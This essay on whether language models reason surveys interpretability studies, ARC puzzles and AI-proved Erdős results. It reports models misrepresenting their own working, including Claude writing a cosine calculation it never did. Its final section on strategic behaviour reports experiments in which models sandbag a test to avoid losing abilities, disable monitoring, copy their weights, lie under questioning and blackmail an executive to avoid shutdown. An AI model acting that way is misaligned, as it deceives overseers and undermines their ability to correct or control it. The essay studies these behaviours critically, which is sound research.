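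These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. In a couplet about boxes of books, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In the couplet about the carrot, the intervention worked only at the line break, which suggests that Claude chose the final word there.

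This planning extends only a few words ahead and involves no obstacles. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan its rhymes, or the researchers' substitute model misses some of the features. Still, although Claude was trained largely to predict the next token, it considered two possible endings and fitted the earlier words to the one it chose.

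Working backwards can also mislead a reader. In another test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate such a cosine in a forward pass. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed it had divided 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for either number moved its answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's working changed to match. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

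The written steps therefore misrepresented the computation. But the model still reasoned, because working out which number gives 4 when multiplied by 5 is a valid inference. It worked backward from the answer, then wrote the steps as if they had led to it.

### Adding without carrying

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds the last digit using what amounts to an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this in their graph of the model's computation, and suggest that Claude learned to explain sums from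 people's explanations, separately from learning to do them.

Claude also uses this table entry when the addition isn't written out. The feature became active when Claude had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude wrote 1998.

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), gave a less flattering description of arithmetic in language models. It examined four open models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers swapped internal outputs between different arithmetic problems to find which neurons affected the answer. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to explain most of its performance on each of the four operations.

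Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and a second neuron does the same for numbers that end in 8 and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both raise the probability of 158, 168 and 178, but of these the third raises only 158. None of the neurons computes the subtraction, but their small contributions together make the right answer the most probable one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

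They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of this kind. Switching off one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the problems to which it applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining heuristics could often make up for the loss. When the model got a sum wrong, more heuristics applied on average than when it got one right, but their combined support for the right number was slightly weaker.

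Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Memorization is easy to rule out, because there are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and 3,200 neurons storing one sum each could not cover them.

The first half is less certain, because the two studies seem to have found much the same parts. "Near 92" is a heuristic about a range, and "ends in 5" is a heuristic about a last digit. Lindsey and colleagues also explain how the two fit together. If the estimate is always less than five away from the true sum and the last digit is always right, only one answer is possible, and it is correct. That is a good method of addition, whereas an unordered collection of heuristics would not guarantee a correct answer. If the estimate is sometimes further off, the model should make mistakes of exactly ten.

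The 2024 result also depends on how the models read numbers. The four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, while the method children learn needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model given one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently. They also chose which types of heuristic to look for, so they could have missed patterns that people wouldn't think of.

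### Words turned into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something much closer to a rule. They gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and an unfinished third. The words were random, so the model could not rely on associations between them. It completed 95% of the patterns correctly. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on similar patterns and took the infants' success as evidence that the human mind manipulates symbols.

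The mechanism has three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each example with the words before it. They pass on the position of the matching word, not the word itself. The second "lamp" in "lamp river lamp" thus gets the label A.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look back at the labels on the last words of the complete examples. If both are A, they predict that the next label is A.
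3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word with that label in the unfinished group, such as "moon" in "moon door", and copy it to the output.

To test the first stage, the researchers compared "lamp river lamp" with "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it has the role of A in one and B in the other. They copied the heads' output from the second kind of prompt into a run on the first. If the heads transmit only the word, nothing should change. If they transmit its role, the model should switch from "moon" to "door". Write $f$ for the model's score for a word before the change and $f^*$ for its score afterwards. The effect is

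$$s=\big[f^*(\text{door})-f^*(\text{moon})\big]-\big[f(\text{door})-f(\text{moon})\big]$$

and a large positive value means that the change moved the model towards the answer for the other pattern. A small set of heads had high values. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. In a comparison with low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same effect.

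The labels weren't perfectly abstract, since the heads in the first two stages still output some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a model's reasoning varies with its subject matter. That explanation would fit Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that some heads in models respond to structure and others to content.

Li and Webb studied what makes a network develop such labels. They replaced the network's internal signal for ABA with its signal for ABB, or the reverse, and measured how often the answer switched to that of the other pattern (the *flip rate*). For networks trained on 100 tokens, the rate rose from 5% with two patterns in the training data to 95% with ten. Variety in the data mattered far more than the design of the network. Even a simple network without attention heads reached 100% when trained on 10,000 different tokens. This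 counts against Marcus's long-defended view that engineers need to build in symbol manipulation.

Some networks changed their method during training. Those with few tokens first reached high accuracy with a flip rate near zero, apparently by using word statistics. Their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training, while a test score would hardly have changed.

These small networks developed only the first of the three kinds of head and applied the pattern in another way, so the mechanism in Llama isn't the only one that works. A high flip rate means that the network records which pattern applies and uses that record. With two patterns to distinguish, the record is a variable with two values. That is much less than the ability to reason about anything that can be put into variables, which the word "symbolic" may suggest.

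### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

School mathematics problems are a little closer to ordinary reasoning. In GSM-Symbolic, Apple researchers found that one irrelevant clause could ruin a model's answer, and they took this as a sign of pattern matching. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for where the computation goes wrong, working mainly with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

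In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Qu and Gomes propose that the model solves such problems in four stages:

| Stage | Complete by layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the story | 22 | quantities $x$, $y$, $z$ and a price $u$ |
| Choose the operations | 36 | $(x-y-z)\times u$ |
| Insert the numbers | 40 | $(16-3-4)\times 2$ |
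| Calculate | 80 | 18 |

Probes provided evidence for three of the stages. At the position just before the answer, they could detect words like "Janet" and "ducks" 78% of the time in the early layers, but did little better than chance from layer 22 onward. They could detect the numbers from the problem at layer 40, and the answer only later. They couldn't detect which operations the model chose, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms. For that stage, the researchers swapped internal states between problems that differed by one operation.

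Much of this evidence comes from problems that the model answered without writing any steps. It solves only 24% of the problems this way, compared with 95% when it can write out steps. The first stage looked much the same when the model wrote out its steps, but the later stages were less distinct because the text already contained the numbers and the answer.

Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Qu and Gomes wrote new ones. The irrelevant clauses in these problems lowered the model's accuracy with a chain of thought from 95% to 78%, while neutral clauses containing the same numbers lowered it only to 90%. The researchers then took problems that the model had solved with the neutral clause but not with the distracting one, and replaced its internal representation of the distracting version with that of the neutral version. Doing this before layer 22 eliminated the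 distracting clause's effect. By layer 36, it made almost no difference. The irrelevant clause therefore causes errors while the model is choosing the operations.

They traced this stage to 297 attention heads. With these heads switched off, the model solved 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously solved, compared with 98% when the same number of other heads were off. As expected, the errors were mostly in choosing operations: two people who didn't know which heads were off classified 91% of a sample of the failures this way, compared with 10% when other heads were off. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city. Without the 297 heads, the model worked out the time per mile correctly but didn't multiply it by 42, and gave 398 minutes for the whole city.

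Repairing the failures was less successful. Some of the 297 heads counteract the distraction, and doubling their output corrected 51% of the failures. But doubling the output of random heads corrected 19%, and doubling that of the heads that promote the distraction corrected 33%, so the division into helpful and harmful heads is evidently rough.

These results weaken the inference Apple's team drew, because a model can have an orderly procedure and still fail when something disrupts one stage of it. They don't refute the sceptics, though, because the stage that failed was deciding which facts matter and what to do with them, which is the part of a word problem that most deserves to be called reasoning. The experiments also don't show how the heads select a plan. They might work out how the quantities are related, or find the most similar type of problem from training.

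### How much the methods can explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The Dallas example therefore doesn't show how often Claude works through an intermediate step.

The method also took the model's attention patterns as given. It could show that Claude used the user's suggested answer, for instance, but not why Claude attended to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since extended the graphs to explain attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a different technique that traces the causes of attention in a single forward pass and needs no substitute model.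 Outsiders can check some of this work, because the tools released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) run on open models. Researchers from EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have helped replicate and extend the results, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs.

Reasoning models are harder to study because a single answer may take thousands of forward passes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes full circuit tracing of long chains as computationally intensive, so researchers use coarser methods. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Alibaba's Qwen3, uses a quick calculation to pick out the written steps that seem to influence the answer most. It then sets the internal states for those steps to zero and checks whether accuracy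 falls more than when other steps in the same text are zeroed. This test is needed because the calculation alone would show only a correlation.

A competition announced in July 2026 addresses the question of whether models reason or match patterns. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it. They have to predict from the model's internal states whether it would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, a probe was right 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's internal signs of confidence was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and both results varied by several points between trials. Researchers can't yet reliably distinguish a robust solution from a brittle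 one by looking inside a reasoning model, at least with these simple methods.

### Rules made of shortcuts

Finding a bag of heuristics in a model isn't enough to show that it matches patterns, nor is finding symbolic heads enough to show that it reasons. A pocket calculator adds numbers with a circuit of logic gates, and a gate with two inputs does nothing more than a table with four rows. None of the gates can add, but the calculator follows the rules of arithmetic because of how its makers connected them. Similarly, a network could follow a rule by combining many small heuristics, so finding heuristics among its neurons doesn't show that it has no rule. One has to find out whether the combination works for every input of the relevant kind. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama's combination of heuristics fails for some sums.

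Finding a reasoning mechanism in one task does not show that the model reasons in others. A model that labels words as A and B in a three-word pattern may do nothing similar when it reads a contract or a murder mystery. Even in the best cases, the mechanism does not meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's strict definition, under which only the structure of the thoughts may cause the step, because the symbolic heads retain some information about the particular word and the route through Texas operates alongside a direct association.

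Yang and colleagues think their result goes against the idea that language models do approximate retrieval. The last stage of their mechanism retrieves a word from the prompt, chosen by its role in a pattern, and the model needn't have seen that word in that role before. Kambhampati might answer that this is still retrieval. But if it counts as approximate retrieval, so does much of what a computer does when it looks up the value of a variable.

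In Li and Webb's experiments, networks learned the general pattern when the data were too varied for shortcuts to work, and otherwise they tended to use the shortcut, at least at first. This suggests that a large model might have fairly general rules for structures that occur with many different contents, such as simple conditionals, and rely on associations where its training text nearly always paired the same contents. But this extrapolates from small networks, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how such changes during training unfold in large models, which learn from mixed data in several stages.

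## Whether models solve problems that have no known solution to copy

Nobody can list all the shortcuts that a commercial model's training data might allow. One way around this is to give the model a problem that nobody has solved. The training text can't contain the solution, so a model that solves the problem hasn't recalled the answer. Many people conclude that it must have reasoned.

That conclusion assumes recall is the only alternative to reasoning. But pattern matching, as Chang and colleagues define it, also gives answers absent from the training data, and a new proof might consist of familiar steps in a new order. A supposedly open problem may also have a forgotten solution. Scientific American calls language models a "mathematical search engine" because they can find proofs in papers that even experts don't know. The mathematician Terence Tao, cited in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath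 Erdős*, therefore speaks of degrees of contamination. At one extreme the model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

### Puzzles made to resist memorisation

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each a "before" and an "after", and must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep the puzzles used for final scoring private.

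*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The third version of ARC-AGI, from March 2026, consists of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The winner of a separate contest on these games scored 72.56%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with special software that preserves its earlier reasoning.

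That software makes a large difference. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier Astra model at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. So the early scores were low partly because models lost their earlier work.

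GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it can't have relied mainly on blind trial and error. ARC Prize found that it wrote out each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. This looks a lot like the symbol manipulation that Gary Marcus considers necessary, except that the model writes the symbols in its text and engineers didn't build them in.

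Still, a right answer doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. In 2025, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on visual puzzles that resemble analogies. Quanta Magazine reports that the models could score very well by using "surface-level" shortcuts. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, and in every example the largest shape is also red. A solver that keeps whatever is red will get the right answer until a puzzle has a small red shape and a large blue one. Keeping the puzzles private doesn't prevent such shortcuts. The games of ARC-AGI-3 probably make them harder to use, because a player with the wrong rule will soon see a move fail.

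Very different programs can also earn points on these tests. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept those puzzles require also occurs in the training puzzles. A high ARC score is therefore good evidence that a system can combine familiar concepts in new ways, but it doesn't show how the system does so.

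### Erdős's grid and the model's answer

Some problems in mathematics have remained unsolved for decades despite experts' efforts. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$.

A grid has more pairs of points at distance 1 if we shrink it until some longer distance becomes 1. In a grid of whole-number coordinates, a point far enough from the edges has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 12 at distance 5, and 32 at distance $\sqrt{1105}$. The 12 are reached by moving 5 along one axis, or 3 along one and 4 along the other.

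The number 1105 works well because it equals 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes splits in two among the *Gaussian integers*, the numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$ and $i^2=-1$. For example, $5=(2+i)(2-i)$. Choosing one factor from each pair gives a step of the right length, so every further prime of this kind doubles the number of possible steps. But the primes get larger, which makes the steps longer, and the grid then needs many more points. Taking this into account, Erdős's construction gives about

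$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. As $n$ grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero. Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many $n$, some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

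Erdős had kept the Gaussian integers and added primes, whereas the model kept a fixed set of primes and changed the number system. It used a sequence of *number fields*, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations. A field's *degree* measures the size of the extension, and the field containing the Gaussian integers has degree 2. In a suitable field of degree $2f$, a single prime can split into $f$ pairs of factors instead of one pair. Choosing one factor from each pair gives $2^f$ possibilities, and doing this for $t$ primes gives $2^{tf}$, without using larger primes.

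These choices fall into $h$ classes, where $h$ is the field's class number, and only choices in the same class can be compared to produce a step of length 1. At least one class must contain $2^{tf}/h$ or more choices. For this number to be large, $h$ must grow more slowly than $2^{tf}$. The model therefore took its fields from an *infinite class field tower*, a sequence in which $h$ grows no faster than $c^f$ for some constant $c$, and used enough primes to make $2^t$ much larger than $c$.

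The number of points also grows exponentially with $f$. Suppose there are at most $A^f$ points, and that counting each unit-distance pair from both ends gives at least $A^fB^f$, with $B$ greater than 1. Then

$$A^fB^f=(A^f)^{1+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\log B}{\log A}$$

$\varepsilon$ no longer depends on the degree, so the advantage doesn't shrink as the arrangement grows. For example, if $A$ were 1,000 and $B$ were 2, $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.1 for every $f$.

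### Old parts in a new arrangement

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version with their comments. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain that most of the parts already existed. Number theorists had known about infinite class field towers since the 1960s, and coding theorists had used them to build high-dimensional lattices. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had made a similar argument about classes. The new step was to apply these ideas to points in a plane and let the degree grow while the primes stayed fixed.

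That step is less obvious than it looks in hindsight. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed field. Sawin showed that every such field gives essentially the same bound as before, so someone who tried one after another would see no reason to continue. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample. He thought of increasing the degree but considered it "very scary", since the approach often fails and there are many quantities to keep under control.

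This counts against the idea that the model simply imitated the closest known argument, because doing so would have led it back to the old bound. Its proof also balanced the number of primes against the size of the tower, a step that a method published in 2021 would have made unnecessary. A model copying a finished argument would probably have produced a simpler proof.

Timothy Gowers, who also contributed to the paper, suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Let $k$ be the length, in bits, of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and $t$ the time the expert would then need. The difficulty is roughly

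$$2^k+t$$

because an expert without hints could try all $2^k$ possible series. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short. He thinks that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, on how few different distances $n$ points can have, would have needed a longer one. He admits that this is speculation, but it makes the phrase "familiar moves" a little more precise.

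Several of his colleagues also see limits to the achievement. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had met to look for one and spent as long on it as they did on the model's proof. A column for the Mathematical Association of America credits the model mainly with assuming that Erdős was wrong and persisting with known methods. Persistence helps explain why the model succeeded first, but not how it recognised the right combination among so many wrong ones. Arul Shankar examined the model's chain of thought and noticed that it went quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. At one point the text suggests that enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

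This account of the search may be inaccurate, because outsiders have only OpenAI's rewritten summary of the chain of thought, and even the original text might not have matched the computation inside the network. The proof itself is better evidence. Its parts have to fit together exactly, and a few wrong choices about the primes or the field would have produced only the old bound or no result. The model reasoned, if reasoning means combining known steps correctly and finding new solutions. The proof is weaker evidence that the model can invent concepts as unfamiliar as those in the hardest human proofs.

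Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sawin, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues later used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

### Hundreds of results

A single success could be luck after a very large number of attempts. OpenAI's release of hundreds of manuscripts in October is more informative because we know roughly how many problems the model received. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Of the 372, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language. OpenAI withdrew three results, and 14 others needed repairs.

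The model succeeded without close supervision. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues put the average computation at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which rules out thousands of agents trying everything. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible options at each has $10^{100}$ possible sequences, too many to try, so something has to select the promising ones. On Cameron Buckner's view, refined judgements of similarity could do this and would count as inference.

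The mathematician Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that his own favourite technique appeared in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and adds that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks that they use repeatedly. If reusing a trick in an unexpected place is mere retrieval, then so is much of human mathematics. Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), thinks people could do many new things with the "clever new ideas" in the papers once they understood them.

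Some still suspect that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples. Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't claim this had happened. In August, he observed that most of the famous problems AI had solved by then were settled by counterexamples.

He also pointed out that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. That means there is a number $N$ beyond which no exceptions occur, so $N$ is formally a counterexample to the claim that exceptions go on forever. But nobody would describe the theorem that way, since nearly all the work is in proving something about every number beyond $N$.

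Later figures don't support the suspicion. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, and Leech and colleagues classify most of the results as general proofs.

One of the October results is Quasi-Riemann, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens, another mathematician who responded to Proofs and Prompts, had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Quasi-Riemann is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so a single lucky example couldn't prove it.

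The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is similarly general, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that people with heavy AI assistance also solved some of the dozens of other open problems settled in recent months. The unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do alone, although the problem is less famous.

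Tao has complained that evidence of this kind rarely comes from controlled experiments. Companies announce successes more readily than failures, and often don't disclose the costs or the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore selected 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The model behind the October results was probably stronger and worked on a different list of problems, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. But even a model that sometimes makes discoveries will fail at most hard problems.

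### Problems that can be marked

The sceptics' best reply is that all these proofs are sound but the ability behind them may not extend far beyond mathematics. Models get unusually clear feedback when they train on mathematics, because a proof is either correct or not. If Subbarao Kambhampati is right that models use this feedback mainly to get better at "stitching together" plausible steps, success in mathematics needn't carry over to questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a company should enter a new market or whether a historian's explanation is convincing. When Hong tested models on real work at Epoch AI, even the two that scored highest on the institute's general capabilities index fell short of its standard for employees.

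During training, checking shows which attempts to reinforce. Afterwards, it separates the successes from the failures, which matters a great deal when a model succeeds on 9% of problems. If the model also wrote a convincing but wrong proof for each of the other problems, a reader without a checker would be misled about ten times for every genuine result. Wood raises a related concern about the unit distance proof, which is that the public doesn't see how often models' claimed proofs have been wrong. In law or politics, failures are harder to discard.

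This reply is limited, because a clear training signal explains how a model might have acquired an ability, not what the ability is. Children also learn arithmetic by having their sums marked, and some of them learn a general method. OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as general-purpose rather than trained specifically for mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck says it didn't use Lean, so while working it had to decide for itself which unfinished ideas deserved more effort, which is already an open-ended judgement. Kambhampati could answer that training on many marked problems taught the model to recognise promising ideas in mathematics but not in other fields.

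The poor results on office work are also inconclusive. A model may reason well and still fail because, unlike an employee, it doesn't know the institute's habits and hasn't seen earlier reports. GPT-6 Astra's strong results on games with hidden rules show that the ability to solve problems without a known solution isn't limited to proofs and programs, but games also have definite outcomes.

### Experiments that could decide

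Problems on which a successful method breaks down could provide some new evidence. Sawin examined whether the new construction would also help with the problem Guth and Katz studied. It faces serious obstacles there, because each small prime contributes far less than it does for unit distances. A system that imitates how successful proofs look would probably write a similar proof anyway, while one that tracks what each step contributes should notice that the contributions are now too small for the proof to work. Sawin's explanation is now public, so a fair test would need problems whose obstacles nobody has described online.

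Another experiment would train a model only on text from before an important discovery and then ask it for the result. Guth and Katz's proof would be a good choice, since Gowers thinks it would require a long series of hints. If models found proofs only when the necessary hints were short, that would support the view that they do something like approximate retrieval, though of very abstract patterns. If they found a proof that needed surprising ideas from distant fields, that would be much harder to explain as retrieval. Laboratories could also publish unedited chains of thought and failed attempts, which would show whether a model abandons bad ideas for good reasons or tries so many ideas that one eventually works.

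Researchers could test the sceptics' main reply by giving one copy of a model extra training on mathematics and code, then having experts compare its answers to open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, with those of a copy without that training. The experts wouldn't know which copy had produced which answer. If the extra training improved proofs but not advice, Kambhampati's explanation would look right. If it improved both, success in mathematics would be a warning of what models could soon do in fields where nobody can check the answers.

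## What tests and incidents show about strategic behaviour

Skill at proofs doesn't automatically make a model inclined to deceive people, or good at it, because people, unlike mathematical problems, can react to what the model does.

Strategic behaviour is common and mostly harmless. A model that negotiates a discount for its user chooses its words for their effect on the seller. The behaviour becomes dangerous when a model pursues some aim against the wishes of the people responsible for it, or at the expense of people who never agreed to take part. It has four parts:

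- A persistent goal: the model keeps working towards the same result over many steps and after setbacks. The goal may come from a user's instructions or from training, and it needn't involve any feeling of wanting something.
- Knowledge of its situation: the model uses facts about where it is running, who is watching and what they can do.
- Choice of means: the model picks actions for their expected effects and changes them when people respond in unexpected ways.
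- Concealment: the model hides its aims or actions from someone who might stop it. In scheming, that someone is the people who oversee it.

A model can do damage with only one or two of these, but planned deception needs all four. A model could also imitate all four from stories in its training text. One way to tell inference from imitation is to change a fact that matters to the plan while keeping the rest of the story the same. The model's actions should then change if it is working them out from the facts, but not if it is following the mood of the story.

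### The first demonstrations

In December 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They gave six models a set of files and a goal, usually with an instruction to pursue it at all costs. In one case the goal was to promote renewable energy, and the files showed that the company running the model cared more about profit and planned to replace the model. Five of the six models did something underhand in at least one of six types of scenario, such as disabling a monitoring program or trying to copy files presented as their own weights to another server. When researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 afterwards, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers.

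All four parts were present, but the experimenters had supplied the goal and left the relevant facts where the model would find them. The model's choice of means is more informative. In one scenario, models took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the files gave it a reason to do well. Because the questions were equally easy in both cases and only the consequence of a high score had changed, the gap is good evidence of inference, though the inference took few steps.

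In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had a model manage the email of a fictional company. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the model faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's.

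So the models responded to a relevant fact, the threat. But the scenario left them very few other options, and blackmailing an executive who has a secret is a familiar thriller plot. The step from "he has a secret" to "I could threaten to reveal it" is very common in the training text, so imitation explains this result at least as well as calculation does.

### Apes and actors

In the 1970s, several research groups thought they had taught apes to use sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Some people thought she had invented a compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace had raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to settle the matter. He studied video recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied or answered prompts from his teachers.

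In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute see the habits of earlier ape-language research in research on AI scheming. They object to striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, a weak theory of what scheming is, and language that attributes human motives to models. They also point out that many of the researchers already expected to find scheming, as the ape researchers had expected to find language. They don't deny that models could become deceptive, and they want better experiments.

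The criticism applies to some results much more than others. A single chain of thought about escaping from a server is an anecdote without a control, like the story of Washoe and the swan. The arithmetic test avoids this problem because it compared the same model with and without the incentive. The blackmail study also had a control, but its scenario was so contrived that the rates are little guide to how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

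Another sceptical explanation is that the models are playing characters. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a system that produces what some character would say next. On this view, when the character is an AI facing shutdown, the model produces lines like those in the science fiction it was trained on, without having any wish to survive. This explains why a few dramatic details in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much.

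The blackmail experiments provide some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it classified the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which it classified it as a test. If Claude were simply playing a villain in a story, it should have been more likely to blackmail when it classified the situation as a test. But the runs were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so those classified as tests may have differed in other ways that made Claude more cautious.

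Role play is also compatible with inference. An actor playing a chess master still has to find good moves to win a game. The role-play explanation mainly covers where the model's goal comes from, and leaves open how the model chooses the means. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could do real harm if it can send emails or spend money.

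### Games against opponents

Games give clearer evidence about how models choose means to an end, because the experimenter can change which strategy is best without changing the scenario. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none.

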